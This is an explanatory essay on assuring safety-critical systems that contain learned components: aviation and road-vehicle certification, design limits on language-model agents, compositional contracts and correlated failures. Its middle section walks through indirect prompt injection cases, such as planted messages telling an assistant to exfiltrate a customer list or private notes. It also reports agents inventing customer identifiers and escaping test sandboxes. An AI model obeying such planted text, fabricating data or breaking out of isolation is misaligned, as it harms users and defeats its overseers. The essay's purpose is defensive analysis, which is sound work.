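Many cars already have a guard in the form of automatic emergency braking, though it usually backs up a human driver. Bloomfield and Rushby report tests by the American Automobile Association in which the systems of the time were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but didn't help at all with side collisions at intersections. The results support their view of simple guards. Such a guard can prevent some of the accidents it was designed for, but a self-driving car that relied on it alone would have no protection from other kinds.

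In 2024, American regulators finalised a rule that will require automatic emergency braking on all new passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029. The rule sets a higher standard than the voluntary one to which manufacturers had built the tested systems.

Embraer's Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System (ROAAS), a recent system for airliners, warns pilots if they might run off the end of a runway but leaves the response to them. According to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026), it continually recalculates the landing during the final approach, taking account of the aircraft's speed, mass, flaps and brakes, as well as the condition of the runway. If the remaining distance may be too short, the system alerts the crew, who can abandon the landing or, after touchdown, change how they brake.

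This division of work limits the harm a mistake can do. After a false alert, the crew may fly an unnecessary second approach. If the system misses a dangerous landing, they still have their own judgement and the calculations they made before the approach. But a crew that has come to rely on the alerts may be slower to notice the danger.

### Certification in aviation

Airliner certification is based on traceability. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, explains that manufacturers must connect the software's behaviour to written requirements and show by testing that it meets each one. They must also examine what happens when equipment fails or sensors supply poor data. An engineer can trace a conventional braking guard's figure of 43.3 metres to a formula and a requirement, but can't trace a network's weights in this way.

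When existing rules don't cover a design feature, regulators can issue a special condition, which sets extra requirements for it. The Brazilian aviation agency Anac (2025) announced one for AI in aircraft, including neural networks and machine learning, in connection with the certification of Embraer's ROAAS. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved the system in July 2026, so operators in Europe can now use it.

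Another early candidate is a detector from the company Daedalean, which uses cameras and machine learning to find other aircraft. In 2025, the American pilots' association AOPA reported that American and European regulators were reviewing it together, and that no regulator had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois likewise expected runway alerting to come first and traffic detection next.

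Europe doesn't yet have general rules for certifying learned components. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as aviation's response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. They cover assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency still had to respond to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

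The agency's guidance on more autonomous systems is at an earlier stage. In June 2026, it published a draft concept paper that extends its previous guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to what it calls advanced automation. With advanced automation, according to EASA (2026), the human user may be somewhere else or not present at all. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

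SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are jointly writing a standard for developing and assuring learned components, designated ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, SAE International (2025) was aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists it as a draft and gives a new target of 31 December 2026. The group plans to publish supporting information, example applications and an analysis of reinforcement learning by mid-2027. Until the standard is finished and regulators accept it, manufacturers will have to agree on much of the evidence case by case.

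Pilots have asked regulators to make transparency a requirement. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, as saying that black boxes are unsuitable when people can't understand or track how these systems reach decisions. The association adds that calling a system AI doesn't justify a lower level of control or understanding. The dependability perspective is less demanding, since it would allow an opaque network to recommend a flight path if an assured guard could reject every dangerous recommendation. The pilots might still not know why the network recommended that path.

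### Standards for road vehicles

Road vehicle standards separate two kinds of hazard. ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a memory fault that corrupts a distance reading. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even though every part works as designed. A network that misclassifies a pedestrian falls mainly under ISO 21448, because none of its components has broken.

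ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the learned component, control the quality of its data and assemble an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before it has agreed on a full standard. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a broader technical report on AI and functional safety also published in 2024, provides information but sets no requirements. Manufacturers don't have to follow ISO documents unless a regulator or customer requires it.

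UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is also based on a safety argument. According to the National Academies, developers must support each safety claim with evidence and reasoning. For the braking guard, one claim would be that the car can stop within 43.3 metres, and another that its distance readings are accurate enough. Brake tests and the stopping-distance formula can support the first claim, but the second is much harder to support if the readings come from a neural network.

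## Can the actions of a language-model agent be confined by design?

Language models also need safeguards when developers give them tools. An agent that can read a company's e-mail, search its files, send messages and make payments for its staff can also leak a customer list or pay the wrong person. Its developers therefore have to decide what it can do when the model goes wrong.

### Instructions and data in the same form

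A conventional program keeps its instructions separate from the data it works on. If a customer types "delete all orders" into the name field of a well-written order form, the program stores those words as the customer's name. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens, and it can rely only on its training to distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest of the text.

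An outsider can therefore attack an agent by writing instructions into an e-mail or web page that it will read, which is called indirect prompt injection. The damage depends on the agent's permissions. A model that can only summarise an e-mail might produce a misleading summary, but one that can also open files and send messages might send the files to the outsider.

Developers train models to resist such instructions, and this helps. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tried 949 attacks on each of five models. The attacks succeeded 36 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against the newer GPT-5.5. But the researchers warn that stronger attacks might still work on GPT-5.5, because attackers who adapted their methods in a large public competition succeeded against every leading model tested. Several groups have therefore designed limits that don't depend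 on how the model responds.

### Separating planning from reading

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent between two language models. The first, which I will call the planner, sees the user's request and decides what to do, but never sees untrusted text. The second, the reader, sees the untrusted text but has no tools. An instruction hidden in an e-mail can mislead the reader, but the reader can't act on it.

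Even with this division, an attacker can influence the contents of what the program sends. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses an assistant that answers an e-mail with the help of the user's private notes. The reader drafts the reply, and the planner's program sends it. A malicious e-mail can make the reader copy the notes into its draft. The program then follows the right steps but sends the notes to the attacker.

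CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, also tracks where each piece of data came from. The planner writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A conventional program, the interpreter, runs the plan and attaches tags to every value. The tags record the value's sources and who may see it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against the policies people have written for that tool, then allows or refuses the action.

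Nikolaou and colleagues illustrate this with a three-line plan. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's e-mail address in the team's messages and tell him that the meeting is at 3 pm.

1. *Planning*: the planner sees the request and a description of the tools. Its program fetches the messages, asks the reader for Bob's address, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.
2. *Fetching*: the interpreter fetches the messages and tags them as untrusted. The planner doesn't see them.
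3. *Reading*: the reader looks for the address. Suppose an outsider has planted a message that tells the assistant to send him the customer list. The reader can't open the list or send anything, so the most it can do is return the wrong address.
4. *Checking*: the interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, because it came from the messages. It then applies the policy for sending e-mail.

The customer list is safe because no line of the program opens it. Whether the meeting notice goes out depends on the policy. A policy that forbids using an address from an untrusted source would stop the assistant from writing to the outsider, but also from writing to the real Bob. A looser policy might permit any address as long as the recipient is allowed to see the contents. Under that policy, a confidential file could not go to the outsider, but the notice could if the company doesn't treat meeting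 times as confidential.

The tags also prevent the leak in the private notes example. The reader's draft is tagged private because one of its inputs was private, so the interpreter blocks it from being sent. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives a machine-checked proof that this protection holds whatever the reader does. But in this example the interpreter blocks every reply based on the notes, including legitimate ones.

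Tags can miss information that passes through a program's choices. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no", with a public tag, and changes it to "yes" only if the private notes mention a merger. If they don't, the line that makes the change never runs and the variable keeps its public tag, but anyone who sees "no" learns that the notes don't mention a merger. Garby (2026) points out in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL can fail to tag a value in such a case. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to track choices as well as data.

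### Fewer attacks and fewer finished tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest of the five models. In a separate test with planted instructions, CaMeL reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. The researchers had set no policies, so this protection came only from keeping untrusted text away from the planners.

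Most of the failed tasks failed because the planner has to write the whole program before it sees any data. If a message gives Bob's address as "see the attached staff list", an ordinary agent can open the attachment. A CaMeL agent can do so only if the planner allowed for it in advance. Untrusted data can affect which of the planned steps the program takes, but it can't add a step. This rule stops the attacker, but it also stops the agent from responding to harmless data that the planner didn't anticipate. Stronger models probably lose less performance under CaMeL because they anticipate more of what might happen.

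*SecureClaw* (2026), a paper by the makers of a rival system, reports a less favourable result for CaMeL. None of 629 attacks succeeded against it, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30 per cent), compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The makers had an interest in the outcome and had to adapt CaMeL's published code to run the comparison. Some of the failures may also be due to the underlying model, because a weak model may fail many tasks without any protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that unprotected models completed between 23 and 89 per cent of the same 97 tasks.

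### A proof for whatever the model does

CaMeL protects an agent only if its interpreter works correctly, and the interpreter is ordinary software that may have bugs. In May 2026, Moon and Varshney's *Containment Verification* proposed proving that the software around a model enforces its rules. Every effect on the outside world must pass through a typed boundary, which accepts only actions of a few fixed forms. For an office assistant, one form might be "send this text to this address".

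Suppose the company's rule is that the assistant may write only to people in the company's address book and may send at most 20 e-mails a day. The boundary program counts the e-mails sent each day, starting from 0. When the model outputs a request to send an e-mail, the program checks that the address is in the book and that the count is below 20. If both are true, it sends the e-mail and adds 1 to the count; otherwise it does nothing.

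The proof has the same form as the one for the island's battery. The count starts within its limit and stays there, because the program sends an e-mail only when the count is 19 or less. The program also never sends one to an address outside the address book, so no sequence of actions can break the rule. This holds whether the model is honest, confused or under an attacker's control, because the verifier represents the model as a procedure with no contents that can return any action of the permitted forms.

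Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. Its boundary has four kinds of action. The rules let the agent read files only inside a chosen folder, use only approved tools, and take at most a set number of steps. They wrote one simplified model of the framework, in which the rules are easy to prove, and a second that follows the program more closely. They proved that every step of the second matches a step of the first, so the rules hold for both. Language models produced the specifications and proofs, and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, checked them.

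Moon and Varshney tried the method in four runs on two agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking at most 2.5 seconds for each path through the program. Producing the proofs took more work, with the language models using between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens per run. They also gave the finished program both permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only the permitted ones. These results are good evidence that the method works for a small framework. Moon and Varshney have yet to test it on the larger frameworks that companies use, which may have dozens of kinds of action.

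A proof that the agent takes only permitted actions provides very little protection if one of those actions is "run any command on this computer". The proof also can't cover the meaning of what the agent writes, so the office assistant could send 20 false statements to people in the address book without breaking the rule.

### What the proof leaves out

The guarantee depends on every effect passing through the boundary. If the assistant can open its own network connection, it can send e-mail that the boundary program never counts. A flaw in the operating system could open a similar route. Moon and Varshney mention a Linux flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. They therefore recommend running the verified program inside a sandbox, so that a bug in one layer doesn't remove all the protection.

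Sandboxes can fail too, because their protection depends on how well they are implemented. In 2026, agents from several developers reached external systems from test environments that were supposed to be isolated, as OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Anthropic's disclosure of July 2026 describe.

The proof also covers only a mathematical model of the program, and the running program may behave differently. Moon and Varshney's model leaves out timing, hardware faults and concurrency (several parts of a program running at once). Suppose the assistant has sent 19 e-mails and two copies of the boundary program check the count at the same moment. Both find it below 20, each sends an e-mail, and the total reaches 21. The proof is still valid for a program that handles one action at a time.

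A rule can also be true because it has nothing to apply to. "Every recorded e-mail went to someone in the address book" is true if the program never records any e-mails, even if it sends thousands. In one of Moon and Varshney's tests, the template they supplied for the safety rules had no entry for the kind of effect that the second agent produced. When the language model writing the specification had access to the agent's code, it detected the mismatch and left the relevant entry empty. The rule about that entry was then trivially true, and Dafny accepted the proof.

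Moon and Varshney had tried to prevent worthless specifications by deliberately damaging each proof and checking that Dafny rejected it. But this tested other parts of the proof and missed the empty rule. When the language model wrote the rules without seeing the code, it used an existing entry in the template to stand for the new effect, so the rule was not empty. Moon and Varshney suggest adding a test that every rule applies to at least one event that can happen.

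### Does blocking bad actions lead to safe results?

A boundary can block every forbidden action and still leave the user's task unfinished. Dantas and colleagues cite a study in which a checker blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both correctly and safely. They give this finding their lowest certainty rating because it comes from one study that nobody has replicated.

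*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,970 simulated conversations in which an agent changed airline bookings or retail orders. Company policy required the agent, for example, to verify a customer's identity and get explicit approval before a transaction. In some runs the agent acted freely. In others, a second instance of the same language model checked each proposed action against the policy and sent forbidden ones back for revision. The table compares these two arrangements.

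| Model and tasks | Completed safely, no checker | Completed safely, with checker | Completed by breaking a rule, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

Dantas and colleagues say that enforcement reduced safe completion, but the table doesn't support that. Without the checker, almost no tasks ended safely, and with it the share stayed the same or rose slightly. The study is better evidence that this kind of checking fails to make a poor agent safe than that it makes a good agent worse. Both models are small, with about 9 and 20 billion weights, and Sah and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones may recover better after a refusal.

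The most common violation, using made-up information such as a customer's identity or an order number, shows why the checker achieved so little. It occurred in 94 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations. In one conversation without a checker, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent invented a name and postcode, and the simulated shop accepted them. An invented postcode looks like a real one, and a checker that only reads text has trouble telling whether it came from the customer. The checker blocked 94 per cent of forbidden actions on the same retail tasks, but that figure therefore probably doesn't include most of these inventions.

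Sah and colleagues propose that a conventional program should reject any identifier that didn't appear earlier in the session. This is close to what CaMeL's tags do, since both depend on where a value came from rather than whether it looks plausible. The check would stop the agent from using the invented postcode, but the agent would still have to ask the customer for the real one. After nearly 85 per cent of interventions, the agents in the study failed to find a permitted alternative. The arrangements with a checker also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the agent alone.

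A system can steer an agent to a permitted action instead of just refusing a forbidden one. Agent-C, described by Dantas and colleagues, does this by checking rules about the order of actions while the model is still writing its next one. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7 to 100 per cent and task completion from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. These figures are for retail and airline tasks with known rules, so they don't show how well the method would work for an assistant with a wider range of duties.

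Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, makes the correction earlier still by checking CaMeL's whole plan before the agent acts. Suppose a company requires an agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer that may have been hacked. CaMeL by itself might analyse the alert for a long time and detect only at the last step that approval was missing. CaMeLoT looks for a path through the plan that reaches the disconnection without approval. If it finds one, it describes it to the planner, which can add the missing step and try again. To keep the check manageable, CaMeLoT assumes that a loop could run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

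## Do guarantees about the parts add up to a guarantee about the whole?

A proof about a boundary program or a braking guard covers one part of a machine, but the people around the machine need the whole machine to be safe. Engineers can rarely prove the whole machine safe in one step, because its parts together can be in too many states to check. Instead, they prove or test something about each part and try to combine the results, which is called modular or compositional verification.

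### Contracts between parts

The usual tool is the assume-guarantee contract, a component's promise of some behaviour, provided that stated conditions hold around it. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, write a contract as a pair (A, G), where A is the assumption and G the guarantee. A component keeps its contract during a particular run if

A ⇒ G

is true of that run, which means that either the guarantee holds or the assumption doesn't.

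Suppose the delivery robot has a locator, which works out its position from satellite signals, and a planner, which sets its speed. Their contracts are:

- *Locator*: if the robot receives at least five satellites, the position is wrong by less than 1 metre.
- *Planner*: if the position is wrong by less than 1 metre, the speed is safe.

A speed is safe if it lets the robot stop before the next kerb. If the kerb appears to be 3 metres ahead, the planner allows only speeds that let the robot stop within 2 metres.

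When the robot receives at least five satellites, the locator guarantees an error below 1 metre, which is exactly what the planner assumes when it guarantees a safe speed. The joint contract is therefore "if the robot receives at least five satellites, its speed is safe", and nobody had to analyse the two programs together. The proof would also work if the locator guaranteed an error below half a metre, but a guarantee of only 2 metres would leave a gap.

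This method also lets engineers separate the parts they can analyse from those they can't. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) splits a safety property P between two groups of components. One group must satisfy "A implies P", and the other must satisfy A. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) puts the controller and the machine's motion in one group, where established methods work, and the sensor and neural network in the other. This is possible even if networks lack components, as Boiten complains, because the contract treats the whole network as one component. But someone still has to show that the network satisfies A.

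*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that matching contracts aren't enough if the parts interpret the data they exchange differently. Suppose the locator reports the position of an antenna at the back of the robot, but the planner takes this for the position of the front bumper, 0.7 metres further forward. An error of 0.9 metres for the antenna can then become 1.6 metres for the bumper. The robot may drop off the kerb even though each part keeps its contract as its makers understood it.

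### A promise kept 99.9 per cent of the time

Suppose the locator uses a neural network to correct for signals that bounce off buildings, and with five satellites it meets its guarantee for 99.9 per cent of readings. The planner's proof is still valid, but its assumption fails for one reading in 1,000. The joint guarantee weakens to "with five satellites, the speed is safe for at least 99.9 per cent of readings". The contracts guarantee nothing for the remaining readings, whether the error is 1.1 metres or 100 metres.

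If both parts are imperfect and keep their contracts with probabilities p₁ and p₂, both keep them with a probability of at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1

This formula adds up the two failure rates, so it holds whether or not the failures are related. With 99.9 per cent for the locator and 99.8 per cent for the planner, the chance that neither fails is at least 99.7 per cent. For 50 parts at 99.9 per cent each, that lower bound falls to 95 per cent.

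As with the island's grid, the figure also falls when the guarantee has to cover a longer period. A ten-minute trip with one reading a second has 600 readings. If bad readings occur independently, about 55 per cent of trips (0.999⁶⁰⁰) contain none. Without that assumption, engineers can guarantee only that at least 40 per cent of trips (1 − 600 × 0.001) contain none. In practice, bad readings probably cluster, because a glass tower that causes one is likely to cause another a second later. Fewer trips would then have any bad readings, but the robot could drive for a long time with a false position.

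Engineers can add a guarantee for abnormal conditions. For example, they can require the locator to report "position unknown" when it has fewer than five satellites, so that the planner can stop the robot. This doesn't help when the network gives a wrong position without warning despite having five satellites.

Vin and colleagues built a tool that combines proofs, tests and assumptions. In one of their examples, a simulated car brakes for the car ahead. The radar's accuracy is guaranteed if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's is guaranteed in clear air. The camera, which stands in for a learned system, has no guarantee. The car uses the middle of the three readings. That reading always lies between the radar and laser readings, however wrong the camera is, so it is accurate if they both are.

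In 35 per cent of the scenes, the conditions for both guarantees held, so a proof covered the distance estimate. The researchers therefore spent all their testing time on the other 65 per cent. After eight hours, they could guarantee that the car kept its distance in at least 94.6 per cent of cases, compared with 91.6 per cent when they tested the whole car for the same time. For a drone that used satellite positioning, the figures were 99.8 and 99.6 per cent.

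Contracts therefore made better use of the same testing time, but the car could still fail in one case in 18. The results also depend on the simulation and on guarantees the researchers assumed the sensor makers would give. Their calculation treats all the pieces of evidence as independent, so a mistake that affected several would make the researchers too confident in the combined figure.

### Circular promises, hidden interactions and retraining

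Contracts can all be true and still prove nothing if they depend on each other. Rushby's *Modular Certification* gives the example of an aircraft's engine controller and its thrust reverser, which helps slow the aircraft after landing. Each is certified using assumptions about what the other does.

The robot would have this problem if its locator worked only at safe speeds. The locator's contract would guarantee an error below 1 metre if the speed was safe, and the planner's contract would guarantee a safe speed if the error was below 1 metre. A robot moving at an unsafe speed with a position error of 1 metre or more would break neither contract, because both assumptions would be false. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) describe such mutual dependence as a known source of unsound reasoning.

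Engineers can avoid this circular reasoning by taking account of time. Suppose each part's guarantee holds for the next second as long as the other's has held so far. If the robot starts at rest from a known position, both guarantees hold for the first second, therefore for the next, and so on, as in the proof for the island's battery. But this argument works only if the parts never fail. After a single bad reading, the planner's guarantee no longer applies. The planner may then choose an unsafe speed, which voids the locator's guarantee too, and no contract requires either part to recover. A locator that fails once in 1,000 readings could therefore leave the robot without a guarantee for the rest of the trip.

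Contracts also cover only the interactions that someone has written down. Rushby, in *Compositional Assurance*, warns of interfaces that engineers overlook, such as one component affecting another through the machine they both control. In Vin and colleagues' simulation, strong wind tilts the drone, and its camera-based locator loses track of features on the ground, so the position estimate gets worse. Drones also tilt when they accelerate, so a planner that commands sharp acceleration could worsen the position estimate it relies on, even though it sends the locator no data. Rushby also lists unintended interactions through shared resources or faults. Partitioning can prevent many of those, but it can't prevent interactions that happen through the drone's tilt.

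Retraining can make a contract out of date. Suppose the company retrains the locator on more streets, and its average error falls from 0.5 to 0.4 metres. Errors above 1 metre may still have become more common, and the contract depends on how often those occur. The planner's proof remains valid, but the figure of 99.9 per cent applies only to the old network.

Vin and colleagues see an advantage for contracts here, because engineers have to recheck only the part that changed. To be 95 per cent confident that the new locator meets its contract for at least 99.9 per cent of readings, they need about 3,000 independent readings without a failure. That is feasible, but the readings have to represent all the conditions that the contract covers.

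### The arithmetic of redundancy

A company can add a second part to cover for the failures of another. Suppose the robot's vision network and its ultrasonic guard each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same obstacle with a probability of

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that a tenth of the guard's misses have a cause that also defeats the network, such as an obstacle too low for either to detect. Both then miss an obstacle with a probability of about

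1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000

Suppose two detectors each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same obstacle one time in a million. If they share a blind spot that covers one obstacle in 10,000, both miss about 100 times as often. Making the detectors better at other obstacles would hardly change that rate, because misses that coincide by chance add less than one in a million. A third detector with the same blind spot wouldn't help either. Three independent detectors would all miss one obstacle in a billion, but these three would still all miss about one in 10,000. Engineers have to find and remove the shared cause, which is why choosing different sensors matters so much.

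Engineers also can't assume that no shared cause of failure exists. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at the highest levels of reliability, experiments can't justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

In N-version programming, several teams separately write their own versions of a program, and the machine follows the answer that most versions give. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

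Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to read simulated radar data, evaluate 15 conditions and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. It also had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program.

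The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. To calculate how often independent programs would fail together, Knight and Leveson used

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

where P₀ is the probability that no program fails on a given input and P₁ the probability that exactly one does. Both follow from the individual failure rates. Independent programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

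About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results when a computer rounds. The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so similar teaching at one of them doesn't explain the pattern. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

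They claimed only that the assumption of independence failed for this problem, and accepted that N-version programming might still be useful. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, support both points. They gave the original specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the language didn't solve the problem, since 81 of the 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

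Most of the failures came from two conditions that check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle often contains them. When the points lie almost on a straight line, for example, the circle through them is very large.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. The vote corrected mistakes that only one member made, but not the circle mistake when two members shared it. If the programs had failed independently, a group would have averaged less than one failure in the million inputs.

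### Do different language models make different mistakes?

A company might ask several language models to check an agent's actions and follow the majority. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same one of the three wrong options 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Some of this agreement would occur even between unrelated models, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

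In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of them, but the vote gave no way to tell which one was right.

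More capable models don't necessarily provide more independent checks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two independent judges that are each wrong on 8 per cent of cases would both be wrong on 0.64 per cent. At 7.7 times that rate, two judges would both be wrong on about 5 per cent, so the second would catch well under half of the first one's mistakes.

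Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges would provide as much statistical information as n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges based on smaller, openly available models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to 1.4. A mix of 11 strong and weak models was equivalent to 3.8, but its majority was right slightly less often than that of the three leading models (91.5 per cent against 93.3).

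Even comparisons between pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 17 of 330 mathematics problems were answered wrongly by all 67 models tested, while the correlations between pairs predicted about 7. Voting among the models cannot solve a problem that they all get wrong. Seventeen is a small number, however, and any error in the reference answers would also make every model appear to fail.

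These studies used questions with known answers, so they don't measure how often real safety checks fail together. But they are a strong reason not to multiply the failure rates of two language models when one checks the other.

### Accidents in which every part works

Even if failures were independent, some dangers would remain. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that many faults in large systems lie in the connections between components, and that their small programs couldn't reveal such faults. Leveson later argued that safety is a property of the whole system. An accident can happen even when every component works as specified, because nobody foresaw how they would interact.

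NASA's Mars Polar Lander was probably lost in December 1999 even though its parts worked as expected. When its legs unfolded during the descent, the movement could make the sensors in them signal briefly. The investigators thought it most likely that the landing program treated this signal as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. If so, the sensors behaved as they had in tests, and the program followed its written requirements, which didn't mention the false signal. The investigators couldn't confirm this explanation because the lander sent no data during its descent.

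In *Formal Methods and Certification*, Rushby (2008) describes an incident in which redundancy was part of the problem. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London. The crew found some fuel tanks critically low and landed safely in Amsterdam. The aircraft had two fuel computers, and the one that appeared healthier controlled the output. Both reported faults, and the system chose the one that couldn't send any output. Further backups didn't take over because the computers hadn't reported that both had failed. Parts of this system were faulty, so it isn't a pure example of Leveson's argument. But a contract that said "if both computers report failure, the backup takes over" would never have been broken.

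Defenders of modular methods can reply that engineers should also analyse the hazards of the whole system, starting with a possible harm and working backwards to its causes. For the lander, they would ask when shutting off the engines would be dangerous, and then what could make the program shut them off too early. Someone who knew about the leg sensors could point out the false signal, and the engineers could make the program ignore any signal from before the last few metres. They would then have to repeat the analysis, because a fix can create new hazards, as a guard does when it brakes for no reason.

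This is a good reply for interactions that someone on the team can imagine. But Bloomfield and Rushby say hazard analysis "is not an exact science", and even the best methods are imperfect and depend on skill, knowledge and experience. The engineers can't prove that their list of hazards is complete. A machine with 100 components has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so they must choose which combinations to examine. Learned components make this harder. For a simple distance sensor, engineers can ask what happens if the reading is too high, too low or missing. A vision network can be wrong in many more ways, and retraining can change those ways after the analysis is finished.
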